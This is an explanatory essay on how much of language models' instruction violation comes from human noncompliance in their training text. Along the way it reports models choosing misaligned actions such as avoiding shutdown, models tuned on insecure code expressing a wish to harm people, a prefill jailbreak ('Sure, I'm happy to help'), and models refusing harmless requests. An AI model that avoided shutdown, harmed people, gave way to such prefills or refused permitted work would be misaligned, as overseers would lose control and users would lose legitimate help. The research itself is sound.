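# How much of language models' instruction violation comes from human noncompliance in their training text

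## What the question asks and what would count as inherited

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people use them mostly by telling them what to do. An order, request or instruction given to a model is a directive, and an output that does not follow it is an instruction violation. Violations range from minor, such as writing a five-line poem when the user wanted four lines, to serious, such as deleting a file the user said to keep.

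Human noncompliance is a person's failure to do what someone else asked, whether they decline, stop listening, or get it wrong. People have written a great deal about such failures, and language models learn from text that people wrote, so one natural guess is that models violate instructions because people do. How much of the violation comes from human noncompliance in the training text, and how much comes from other sources?

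### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A developer starts with a corpus, a large collection of text, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model goes through the corpus and at each point gives every possible next token a probability. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. This is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. After each batch of text, training adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. So if three in ten replies to some kind of request in the corpus are refusals, the ideal predictor gives refusals a probability of three in ten. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

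The penalty does not reward following a directive. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) starts from the observation that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue with "Give me a recipe for cake", as if the line opened a list of requests. A tuned model, meaning one that has also been fine-tuned, begins "Tiramisu is made by" and goes on to the recipe.

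Fine-tuning is the later and much shorter training that produces this change. In its simplest form, the developer collects pairs of directives and good responses and applies the same penalty as before, but only to the response's tokens. Ouyang and colleagues first did this with about 13,000 prompts when they turned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into an early assistant called InstructGPT. Paid labelers then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a labeler would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant toward outputs that the reward model scored highly. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

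This stage may teach less than it seems to. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand responses without the instructions, so it never saw which answer belonged to which request. In head-to-head comparisons, it beat a conventionally tuned version 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time. This suggests that the model had learned much of the link between requests and answers in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues got nearly the same result with a second model, whose makers had not deliberately put instruction data into its corpus.

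That precaution is harder to take with current systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the same two stages, but the training mix includes both internet text and synthetic data generated by other models. Such a corpus may well contain refusals that no human wrote.

### Refusing, ignoring and misexecuting

A model can violate the tiramisu directive in three ways. It can refuse, saying it cannot help with recipes. It can ignore all or part of the directive and give the standard recipe to a user who wanted one without eggs. Or it can misexecute, attempting the egg-free recipe but getting the quantities wrong. Humans do all three. A colleague may refuse to share a recipe. A survey respondent may tick boxes without reading the items, which psychologists call careless responding. A cook may try to follow the recipe and still put in twice the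 sugar.

The three kinds can be hard to tell apart, because an output with eggs in it looks the same whether the model ignored "without eggs" or tried to comply and failed. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026), a study of small models, avoids this problem by giving instructions that conflict with the usual way of doing a task. A model that still returns the usual correct answer evidently has the skill and has ignored the instruction. None of the three kinds is necessarily a fault. A model that declines to explain how to poison a neighbour violates a directive as its developer intended.

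Researchers define noncompliance differently, so their counts differ. In *CompOrca*, Glass and Miron (2026) labelled all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a fine-tuning collection whose responses came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They marked a response as noncompliant if it withheld the requested content, so misexecution, such as a wrong answer, counted as compliant. They had a language model judge every example five times. It flagged roughly 3% of the collection in each pass, but only 1.28% in all five. Published tools for detecting refusals varied widely, catching between 0.4% and 94.1% of the noncompliant responses in examples that humans had labelled.

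A violation rate is the share of directives in a set that a model violates, so it can't be interpreted without knowing what is in the set. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), the small tuned model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 32% of 11,000 prompts, including 62.7% of the harmful ones and 1.2% of the harmless ones. These figures imply that about half the prompts were harmful, and the 32% mostly results from that mix. The same model would presumably refuse only about 1% of a set of cooking questions.

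How researchers choose the instructions matters just as much. *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, reports that GPT-6 Astra violated 1.1% of the instructions about when to ask for clarification and when to proceed. Across models, this category was among those with the most violations. For the benchmark's multi-turn tasks, annotators started with a task that a reference model could solve and added instructions until the model failed. Instructions chosen this way are useful for distinguishing between models, but the violation rate on them can't be compared with how often employees ignore a memo, because the memo's instructions weren't chosen to make employees fail.

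### The inherited share

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on corpus D and fine-tunes it by procedure T. Write V(D, T) for its violation rate on a fixed set of directives. Now imagine a second corpus D′, identical to D except that wherever a person in the text fails to do what a directive asks, the person does it instead. The developer pretrains a fresh model on D′, applies the same T and tests it on the same directives. The inherited share is the fraction of the violation rate that disappears:

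inherited share = [V(D, T) − V(D′, T)] / V(D, T)

Suppose the model trained on D violates 200 of 1,000 directives and its twin trained on D′ violates 150. The inherited share is then (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.20, or 25%.

| Kind of violation (invented numbers) | Trained on D | Trained on D′ | Inherited share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusing | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Ignoring | 80 | 70 | 12.5% |
| Misexecuting | 60 | 50 | 17% |
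| All | 200 | 150 | 25% |

The overall 25% hides a good deal here: half of the refusals are inherited, and most of the rest would have happened anyway.

Most of the difficulty is in constructing D′. Suppose a forum thread contains a request for a tiramisu recipe and the reply "look it up yourself". In D′, the reply gives the recipe. Deleting the thread would be easier, but it would change more than the compliance. In OpenOrca, Glass and Miron found that noncompliant responses were less than half as long as compliant ones and far more common in reading-comprehension tasks (2.06%) than in examples of step-by-step reasoning (0.14%). Removing them would therefore also change the mix of tasks, and a later change in the model might come from the new mix.

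*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method for experiments of this type. Researchers choose test items on which the model shows some behaviour, find the training documents that might be responsible, edit them, retrain the model over that stretch of the corpus and compare it with the original. In one trial they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions, and the retrained model showed less gender bias. Disobedience is much harder to edit than a pronoun, because the rest of a document may depend on it. If the mutiny in a sea novel were changed to compliance, for example, the remaining chapters would stop making sense.

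D′ keeps requests that have no reply on the page, because nobody in the text has failed to comply. It also keeps refusals written by earlier models, because these are not human noncompliance. If either makes models violate instructions, that effect is not part of the inherited share.

The share is a causal quantity, and as Nadkarni and colleagues point out, a property of the data can have a causal effect without being the only cause. Suppose a refusal occurs only if the corpus contains human refusals and the fine-tuning examples also contain refusals. Removing either one prevents it, so it counts in full toward both causes, and the shares of different causes can add up to more than 100%. The inherited share is also specific to a particular T and set of directives, and it can be negative if the model trained on D′ violates more.

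### Why comparing rates does not settle it

Comparing people's failure rates with a model's cannot replace the counterfactual, because the same rate can have different causes. Suppose that people and a model each fail to do 20% of the things on some list (invented numbers again), the people because they skimmed the instructions and the model because it cannot reliably count words. Training the model on D′ would leave its rate at 20%, so the inherited share would be zero.

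Unequal rates don't disprove inheritance either. Suppose 60% of the replies to some request in the corpus are refusals, and the model has learned this frequency exactly. Under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the model may refuse every time. If the frequency had been 40%, it might never refuse. Both rates would result from the human text, yet neither would equal the human rate. Fine-tuning can also make the rates differ by removing most of the noncompliance the model learned. A tuned model that violates 2% of directives where people fail on 30% could still have inherited all of its remaining violations from the corpus. The corpus also contains only what people wrote down, so the model was never trained on how often they actually comply.

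Comparing models with humans is still useful for finding explanations worth testing, provided that someone measures how the humans behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023) tested both with irrelevant and misleading prompts. It supported the worry that models fail to follow misleading instructions, but rejected the earlier argument that a model that does well with an irrelevant prompt cannot have understood its instructions. It advised against judging models by unchecked assumptions about human behaviour.

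### Four views of where violations come from

The first view is that models copy what people do in text, including refusals and lapses, which would make the inherited share large. The second is that base models fail because ordinary text seldom follows a directive with its answer, which is a gap in the corpus rather than human noncompliance. The third is that models miscount, lose track of a long input or lack the skill, regardless of what people do. The fourth is that fine-tuning causes violations, because it teaches some refusals directly and can reward outputs that miss the directive. Each view could be right about different violations, and the inherited share of refusals may be largely unrelated to the inherited share of word-count errors.

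### The nearest measurements

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured the inherited share directly. An obvious reason is the compute required. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) notes that testing the effect of even one training example takes a whole pretraining run with everything else held constant, so researchers usually estimate such effects by mathematical approximation. Tracing a behaviour back to documents takes less compute but gives weaker evidence. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified documents that strongly activate the internal features behind a kind of misbehaviour, but acknowledges that this is only a correlation. The study lacked the compute to filter or add such documents during training.

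*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) makes an edit similar to the step from D to D′, but on a smaller scale and to T rather than the pretraining corpus. It selects 1,600 of 64,000 fine-tuning examples, replaces their responses with stock refusals in one condition and stock compliant answers in another, and retrains the model each time.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is the closest analogue for pretraining itself, though its subject was text about AI. One 6.9-billion-parameter model was pretrained on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a blocklist had removed most discussion of AI. Both then received the same fine-tuning. Each of thousands of test scenarios offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 44.7% of the time, and the model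 trained on filtered text did so 30.9% of the time. By the formula, 31% of the first model's misaligned choices came from text about AI. After fine-tuning, the rates were 34.9% and 30.8%, and the share fell to 12%. With one added line telling the model that it is an AI assistant, the share is 23%.

These percentages are rough. Each corpus got only one training run, and other documents replaced those the filter removed, so the two corpora also differed in subject matter. Picking a misaligned option also differs from violating an instruction. The two tuned models scored 0.62 and 0.61 on IFEval, a standard benchmark of instruction following, so the filtering had almost no effect on that score.

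Tice and colleagues also trained a model on the ordinary text plus roughly 1% synthetic documents about misaligned AIs. Before fine-tuning, this model chose the misaligned action 50.8% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the model trained only on the ordinary text. After identical fine-tuning, the rates were 26.9% and 34.9% respectively. If D is the enriched corpus and D′ the ordinary one, the share is 12% for the base models and about −30% for the fine-tuned ones.

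Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with toxic language. Adding posts from the forum 4chan to the corpus made their base models more toxic, but after the researchers steered the models away from toxicity, those trained on a moderate amount of toxic text were less toxic than those trained on none. They attribute this to models representing toxicity more distinctly when they have more examples of it, which makes it easier to suppress. If human refusals work the same way, removing them from the corpus could produce an assistant that refuses more.

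## The view that models copy people's failures to comply

The first and simplest of the four views is that a model good at predicting text will violate instructions about as often as the people who wrote similar text.

### Why a good predictor reproduces failures

The view rests on the fact that the pretraining penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. To see why, suppose that a fraction q of the replies to some request are violations. If the model gives violations a probability of p, its average penalty for predicting whether a reply complies is

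−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), so p = q. With q = 0.3, a model that gives violations a probability of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A more compliant model that gives them a probability of only 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93, because its loss on each violation is about 3. Pretraining would therefore raise the compliant model's probability of violations toward 0.3.

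Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), bases a general account of language models on this property. It calls them simulators because training optimises them to continue text realistically and puts no separate pressure on them to be correct. Being realistic includes "predicting humans faithfully even when they are likely to be wrong". Following instructions is only one of the many patterns in human language that a simulator learns.

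On this view, making a model more capable doesn't make it follow instructions better, because a more capable model can also imitate a distracted or stubborn writer more accurately, just as a strong chess player can often guess a beginner's next mistake.

The argument covers botched work as well as refusals. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) observe that base models can write high-quality code but often don't, because it is not always the most probable continuation. The model has the skill but has learned that programmers often write worse code, so its poor code looks to the user like a lack of skill.

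If the argument is right, base models should refuse about as often as their training text suggests and disobey in the situations where people do. Pretraining them on altered text should also change how often they refuse and when they disobey.

### Which people the model copies

If models copy people's failures to comply, how often they fail depends on which writers they copy. A corpus contains both recipe sites where nearly every request gets an answer and forums where hardly any do. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) treats a corpus as a mixture of documents by different authors and tests whether a model can learn to tell those authors apart without labels.

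The test used an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believed one set of statements, the second believed a different set, and the third believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small network on them without labeling the authors. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote like that type 89% of the time.

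The same idea gives a formula for violations. Write z for a type of document:

P(violate | prompt) = Σ P(z | prompt) × P(violate | z, prompt)

The sum is over all document types. The first factor is the probability of each type given the prompt, and the second is how often a directive like this one goes unfulfilled in documents of that type.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user types only a request for a tiramisu recipe. The model assigns a 70% chance that the request comes from question-and-answer text, where 5% of replies are violations, and a 30% chance that it comes from forum chatter, where 60% are. If the user adds a line that makes the page look like a cooking help site, the chances shift to 99% and 1%.

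| Type of document | Violation rate | Contribution at 70/30 | Contribution at 99/1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question-and-answer text | 5% | 3.5 points | 4.95 points |
| Forum chatter | 60% | 18 points | 0.6 points |
| Total | | 21.5% | about 5.6% |

One extra line removes about three quarters of the violations, although the model has learned nothing new about how people behave. Almost all the rest come from the question-and-answer text itself, and even complete certainty about the document type would leave 5%. To get below that, either the user has to write a prompt that points to a more careful group of writers, or the developer has to change the violation rate within the existing group.

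The formula also counts some violations that are not human noncompliance. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that normally marks a conversation. The model closed the quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a Jupyter notebook, a file format that programmers use to combine code and text. This output violates the instruction, but people who write such files are not refusing to write a poem, so it would not count toward the inherited share.

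### From documents to personas

Andreas and janus wrote mainly about models that predict text. Marks and colleagues extend the idea to assistants. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems. Fine-tuning then refines one persona, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

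They also describe a stricter version, in which each fine-tuning example is evidence about who is writing. If the example shows a patient, accurate answer, the hypotheses about the writer that predicted such an answer become more probable relative to the others. In terms of the formula, fine-tuning changes P(z | prompt) but not P(violate | z, prompt). A tuned model's remaining violations would then be those of the sort of person it now imitates, such as a conscientious professional who sometimes overlooks an item on a list.

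The account explains some odd results of fine-tuning. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary coding requests found that the models also expressed a wish to harm people. This broad change did not occur in models trained on the same code with prompts that explicitly asked for it to be insecure. Security holes suggest a malicious or careless author when nobody requested them, but an obedient one when the prompt did. If this generalises, fine-tuning on examples in which the assistant skips a small instruction could make it less compliant elsewhere too.

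There is also some evidence that human habits survive fine-tuning when nobody meant to keep them. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse when it did. The Pokémon case is closer to instruction following, since people also do worse when they panic. But the panic may not have caused the bad decisions, because a difficult position in the game could produce both.

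Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is and report evidence against the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user says they will flip a coin, then pose a harmless probability problem if it lands heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. Asked to continue the user's message, the model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Across many such messages, its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed the model's predictions even when it was not writing as the Assistant.

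Marks and colleagues also cite comparisons of models' internal features before and after fine-tuning. Few features were new (under 1% in one study), but the new ones often related to behaviours such as refusal, which makes it harder to argue that an assistant's refusals come from human ones. They also don't attribute every failure to a persona. When a model miscounts the letters in a word, they think it is probably trying to portray a competent assistant but lacks the ability.

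### How decoding changes a copied rate

How often a copied failure appears also depends on how the system picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Plain sampling draws each token at random according to those probabilities, so a model with a 20% chance of refusing refuses 20% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so at a single choice between complying and refusing, a 20% chance of refusing becomes 0% and a 60% chance becomes 100%.

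Most systems can also be set between the two, using a number called the temperature. The usual method raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, a 20% behaviour falls to about 6% and a 60% behaviour rises to about 69%. As the temperature nears zero, the method approaches greedy decoding.

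*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) works out when a model can outperform the people it imitates. Suppose several people contribute equally to the training data. The predictor with the lowest penalty is the average of their behaviour, so under plain sampling its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best contributor's score. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote among the contributors, which can score higher than any of them if they make different mistakes.

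Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained several models to predict the next move in online games, each on games by players below a certain rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with random lapses added, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble one rated 2000 in this way. The stronger players' games were indeed less varied, so the vote had less to correct.

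Much human noncompliance probably consists of lapses too. One cook misreads the quantity of sugar and another forgets the coffee, but a majority vote among cooks would get both right. Other failures are common to most people, such as ticking the box that says "I have read the terms" without reading them, and a majority vote would make these failures more frequent.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues studied both situations with simulated writers who each knew part of an invented body of facts. In the first experiment, the writers made independent errors. Even when each writer got 20% of the facts right, a model trained on text from 100 writers answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' level.

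When writers share a misconception, a majority vote is no longer reliable. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could still outperform everyone who wrote its training text if people wrote more about subjects they knew well. With enough such writers, the model was nearly perfectly accurate even though each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Something similar may happen with requests. People who have a tiramisu recipe are more likely than others to answer a request for one, and anyone who stays silent leaves no refusal for the model to copy.

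The comparison with voting is flawed for language because greedy decoding chooses between tokens rather than behaviours. Suppose 60% of the replies to a request comply, but they open in so many ways that no first word accounts for more than 10% of all replies. The other 40% refuse, and three quarters of those begin with "Sorry". Then "Sorry" is the most probable first word, at 30%, and greedy decoding will start a refusal even though most writers complied.

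### How minority behaviour gets back in

A defender of the imitation view can reply that a real task seldom involves just one greedy choice. Many systems sample at a temperature above zero, and a long answer contains hundreds or thousands of tokens. If each of 100 independent choices has a 1% chance of a lapse, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts a 20% chance of a lapse to about 6% per choice, but over 20 such choices the chance of at least one lapse is still about 70%.

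The choices are not really independent. Andreas points out that a model does not settle on an author before it starts writing. Each sampled token adds information about the author, and later tokens have to fit it. Sampling "Sorry" makes a refusing author far more probable, so the model will usually go on to refuse. Marks and colleagues note that people can often get a model to help with a harmful request by starting its reply for it with a phrase such as "Sure, I'm happy to help". A 2% chance of an uncooperative opening can therefore become a 2% chance of an entirely uncooperative answer, while a cooperative opening makes later lapses less likely than the simple calculation implies.

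Greedy decoding can also fail over a long task, because it removes a failure only where most writers in the same position would have succeeded. If most people who follow a twelve-step procedure skip the instruction to write down the result, a greedy model that has learned this will skip it every time.

### The precedent of imitative falsehoods

Researchers argued that models copy people's false statements before they made a similar argument about disobedience. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They called a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the model's training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. The models used greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token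 at each step, so this kind of majority vote had not removed the errors.

Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The largest GPT-Neo/J model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size in the same family. This is expected if models imitate their training text, since a larger model learns the text more accurately, including its superstitions. Errors from lack of skill should instead become less common in larger models. For example, GPT-3 gave 1241 × 123 as 14812 instead of 152643, and better training on the same text should reduce mistakes of that kind.

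Lin and colleagues discarded the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437, and then used that experience to write another 380. The 58% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-3 answered truthfully in general. Because they had selected questions this way, they also had reason to check that they weren't just measuring trouble with oddly worded questions. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Truthfulness also declined with size in GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to choose the questions.

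The results also fit the mixture formula. About 38% of GPT-3's answers were truthful with a standard prompt. A prompt that attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully, raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to less than 20%. Andreas stresses that neither prompt contained information about the test questions. They changed only what sort of author the model was likely to imitate.

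TruthfulQA is better evidence that models copy human errors than that they copy human noncompliance. Although a false answer fails to do what the question asks, much of the text that links broken mirrors to bad luck wasn't written to answer a question. That text would still be in the corpus if people had answered every question correctly and followed every instruction.

The decline with size did not last, and by early 2025 the most capable models often had the highest scores on the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably performed close to human level on a version with two options per question. Fine-tuning accounts for part of this, since base models scored well below chat models of similar general ability. But larger base models had also stopped doing worse than smaller ones. Perhaps they had become better at recognising trick questions, which are more likely to appear in text that debunks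 a myth than in text that repeats it.

Multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA should be treated with some caution. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. But models scored about the same on a corrected version, which suggests they relied little on the flaw. If the reversal is real, a failure that shrinks as base models grow could still be copied, because a larger model may also be better at selecting which writers to copy.

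## The view that base models fail because text rarely answers an instruction

A base model can also violate an instruction without imitating a person who refused it, ignored it or got it wrong. When it continues a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe, it may be imitating something like a cooking site's list of recent searches, which shows requests without responses.

The second view is that most of a base model's failures are continuations of this kind. In the mixture formula, they come from documents in which nobody was answering an instruction. They would not count toward the inherited share, because a base model trained on D′, the imagined corpus in which people always comply, would still produce them.

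If this view is right, a base model should already be able to match answers to requests, and a small change that makes it more likely to answer should be enough to get it to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues tested both predictions.

### Training on answers alone

Response tuning trains a model on answers without the instructions. It lowers −log p(response | empty string), whereas conventional instruction tuning lowers −log p(response | instruction). The 1,030 answers came from the LIMA dataset, and the test instructions came from the AlpacaEval benchmark. A judge model compared the response-tuned model's outputs with those of a conventionally tuned version, with a correction for length.

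Response tuning raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 2.4% to 43.3%, and OLMo-7B's from 4.7% to 43.7%.

Some LIMA answers begin by restating the request, which could have taught the model to pair instructions with responses. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find 99 such answers and rewrite them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo-7B still won 43.3% of the time. Replacing the "user" and "assistant" labels in the chat format with "A" and "B" also made little difference, lowering Llama's win rate to 41.8%.

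If the pairing comes from pretraining, base models should already show it. The response-ranking test checks this directly. Hewitt and colleagues took two random instruction–response pairs from a larger collection, Alpaca, and checked whether

p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ is the good answer to the other instruction. A model that guessed would pass half the time. Base Llama-2-7B passed 80.4% of the time and its instruction-tuned version 77.4%. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 74.5% and 74.3%. Instruction tuning had not improved this ability at all.

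A model can rank answers this well and still almost never give one, because the test only compares answers with each other, and all of them can be far less probable than text that isn't an answer. The invented weights below show how response tuning could fix this without teaching the model which answer goes with which instruction. It makes everything that looks like an answer more probable, here by a factor of 100, and the model's existing ranking still determines which answer is most probable.

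| Continuation of "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" | Base model | After response tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another request | 600 | 600 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 10 | 1,000 |
| A good answer to some unrelated request | 0.1 | 10 |

The test is easy in one respect, though, because a random answer from Alpaca will usually be about a different topic. A model could often pass just by matching a text about mascarpone to a question about tiramisu. Passing doesn't show that the model would rank an egg-free recipe above a standard one when the user asked for no eggs.

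### Poems, chess and three rules

Perhaps fine-tuning can push a model toward answering even without good example answers. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on single narrow tasks, such as writing a poem from its title or turning a short request into Python code, then tested them on AlpacaEval's general instructions. The table shows their win rates against the version tuned on LIMA's pairs.

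| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 school maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| 374 Python tasks | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on poems still answered in prose when asked how US states got their names. The maths-tuned model ended many answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number, a format it kept from its training.

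The chess-tuned models were the exception, replying to almost everything, including the question about the states, with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because nearly all the games start with one of a few moves, so training made those openings overwhelmingly probable. If so, pushing a model toward answering only works when the model can still pick an answer that fits.

The last experiment involved no training. Hewitt and colleagues wrote three rules that give each possible next token w a score r(w), and multiplied the base model's probabilities by e to the power of that score:

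p(w) ∝ p_base(w) × e^r(w)

The first rule steadily raises the score of the token that ends the text, by 15 over 250 tokens. The second changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it subtracts 5 from the score of "I", which divides its probability by about 150 before rescaling. The third subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already in the response. With all three rules, base Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, the same share as after training on the best of the narrow tasks. It won 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the list of tokens.

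These rules help a great deal even though they contain no information about recipes or states. This is good evidence that the base model's failures had little to do with missing knowledge of what people want. Hewitt and colleagues lowered the scores of "I", "We" and "should" because base models used these words to refuse without reason. At least some of the failures were therefore refusals, which fits the second view less well because the model may well have copied them from people. The experiment doesn't show how many failures were refusals, because the same list also makes stray formatting symbols less likely and bullet points more likely.

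### From better answers to met requirements

A win rate is a poor measure of instruction violation. The judge picks the better of two outputs, and the better one may still break half of the user's conditions. When the rule-guided model got the question about state names, it gave a description of the size, population and early settlement of the United States, which looks like an answer to the question but doesn't address it.

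*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) showed how much learning the answer format alone can raise a score. A 770-million-parameter model was tuned on a large set of language tasks, with one training example per task. On new classification tasks, the share of its answers that were permitted labels rose from 27% to 97%, and its accuracy rose from about 13% to 43%. Picking a permitted label at random scored 42.6%, so the model could have made nearly all of this gain without using the rest of the instruction.

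An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, ran response tuning on four newer base models and measured compliance more directly. Human raters judged 94% to 99% of the untuned models' outputs unacceptable. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 52,000 answers without their instructions, the raters rejected only 2% of its outputs, compared with 1% for a conventionally tuned version. But under their guidelines, raters could accept answers that missed minor requirements.

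A second test, InFoBench, counts those requirements. It splits each of 500 instructions into separate conditions and reports the share that a model meets.

| Base model | Untuned | Response-tuned | Instruction-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

Response tuning produced 80% to 90% of the improvement that instruction tuning did, which supports the view that these models mainly lacked a habit of answering. But the response-tuned Llama still missed 31% of the requirements, about half as many as the untuned model. Learning to answer the prompt instead of continuing it may not explain that whole reduction, because GPT-4 wrote the training answers, and they may also have taught the model to be thorough.

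An and colleagues also mixed refusals of unsafe requests into the training answers, again without the requests. With 500 such refusals, response-tuned Gemma-2-9B declined 88% of unsafe requests, up from 42% with none, while the conventionally tuned version declined 92%. The response-tuned model also declined 32% of harmless requests that resembled unsafe ones. It never saw which requests the refusals belonged to, so it must have inferred this from what it learned in pretraining. Many of the refusals name what they are refusing, such as help with a crime, which made part of that inference easy. Still, if pretraining pairs requests with suitable answers, it may also pair some requests with refusals.

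### Text that trains a model not to answer

These experiments show that a base model is easy to push toward answering, but not that it fails to answer because instructions in its training text often go unanswered. Testing that would require changing the training text.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) studies how a reply's first tokens affect the rest. Starting the base model Olmo-3-7B's replies with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 42% to 78%. In the later part of the model's training data, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning.

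They then retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint on edited text. First they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. "Okay" still worked as an opening, with 38.3% accuracy in this shorter training run. Next they changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents. Replies that began with "Okay" then posed another question instead of solving the one given, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

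The researchers deliberately reproduced the tiramisu failure with an edit that changed only what usually follows a word and added no refusals or careless answers. The result shows that text can cause continuation, but because the researchers supplied the opening word themselves, it doesn't show how much of an ordinary base model's continuation has this cause.

*The Future of Facts*, a 2026 study of how models learn facts, found a related effect in tuned models. Training them on plain sentences, outside the chat format, strongly degraded their ability to follow instructions. The researchers avoided this by presenting each sentence as a user message with no assistant reply. Statements of fact contain no refusals, so the models can't have copied noncompliance from them. They may have gone back to continuing text, although further training on narrow material can harm a model in other ways too.

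### Base models that have already read instructions

The difference between base models, which continue a prompt, and tuned models, which answer it, was clearer in 2024 than it is now. Many developers have added midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that uses a smaller, more selective mix of text. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models get instruction data at this stage.

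Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B because its developers had not deliberately given it any instruction data, but later OLMo base models were trained on such data. The midtraining collection for OLMo 2 contains 17 billion tokens of it, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, of which 5% come from the instruction collection FLAN and 1.1% from a set made for fine-tuning. These two sources contain about 16 million documents, compared with 1,030 examples in LIMA, yet the resulting model is still called a base model.

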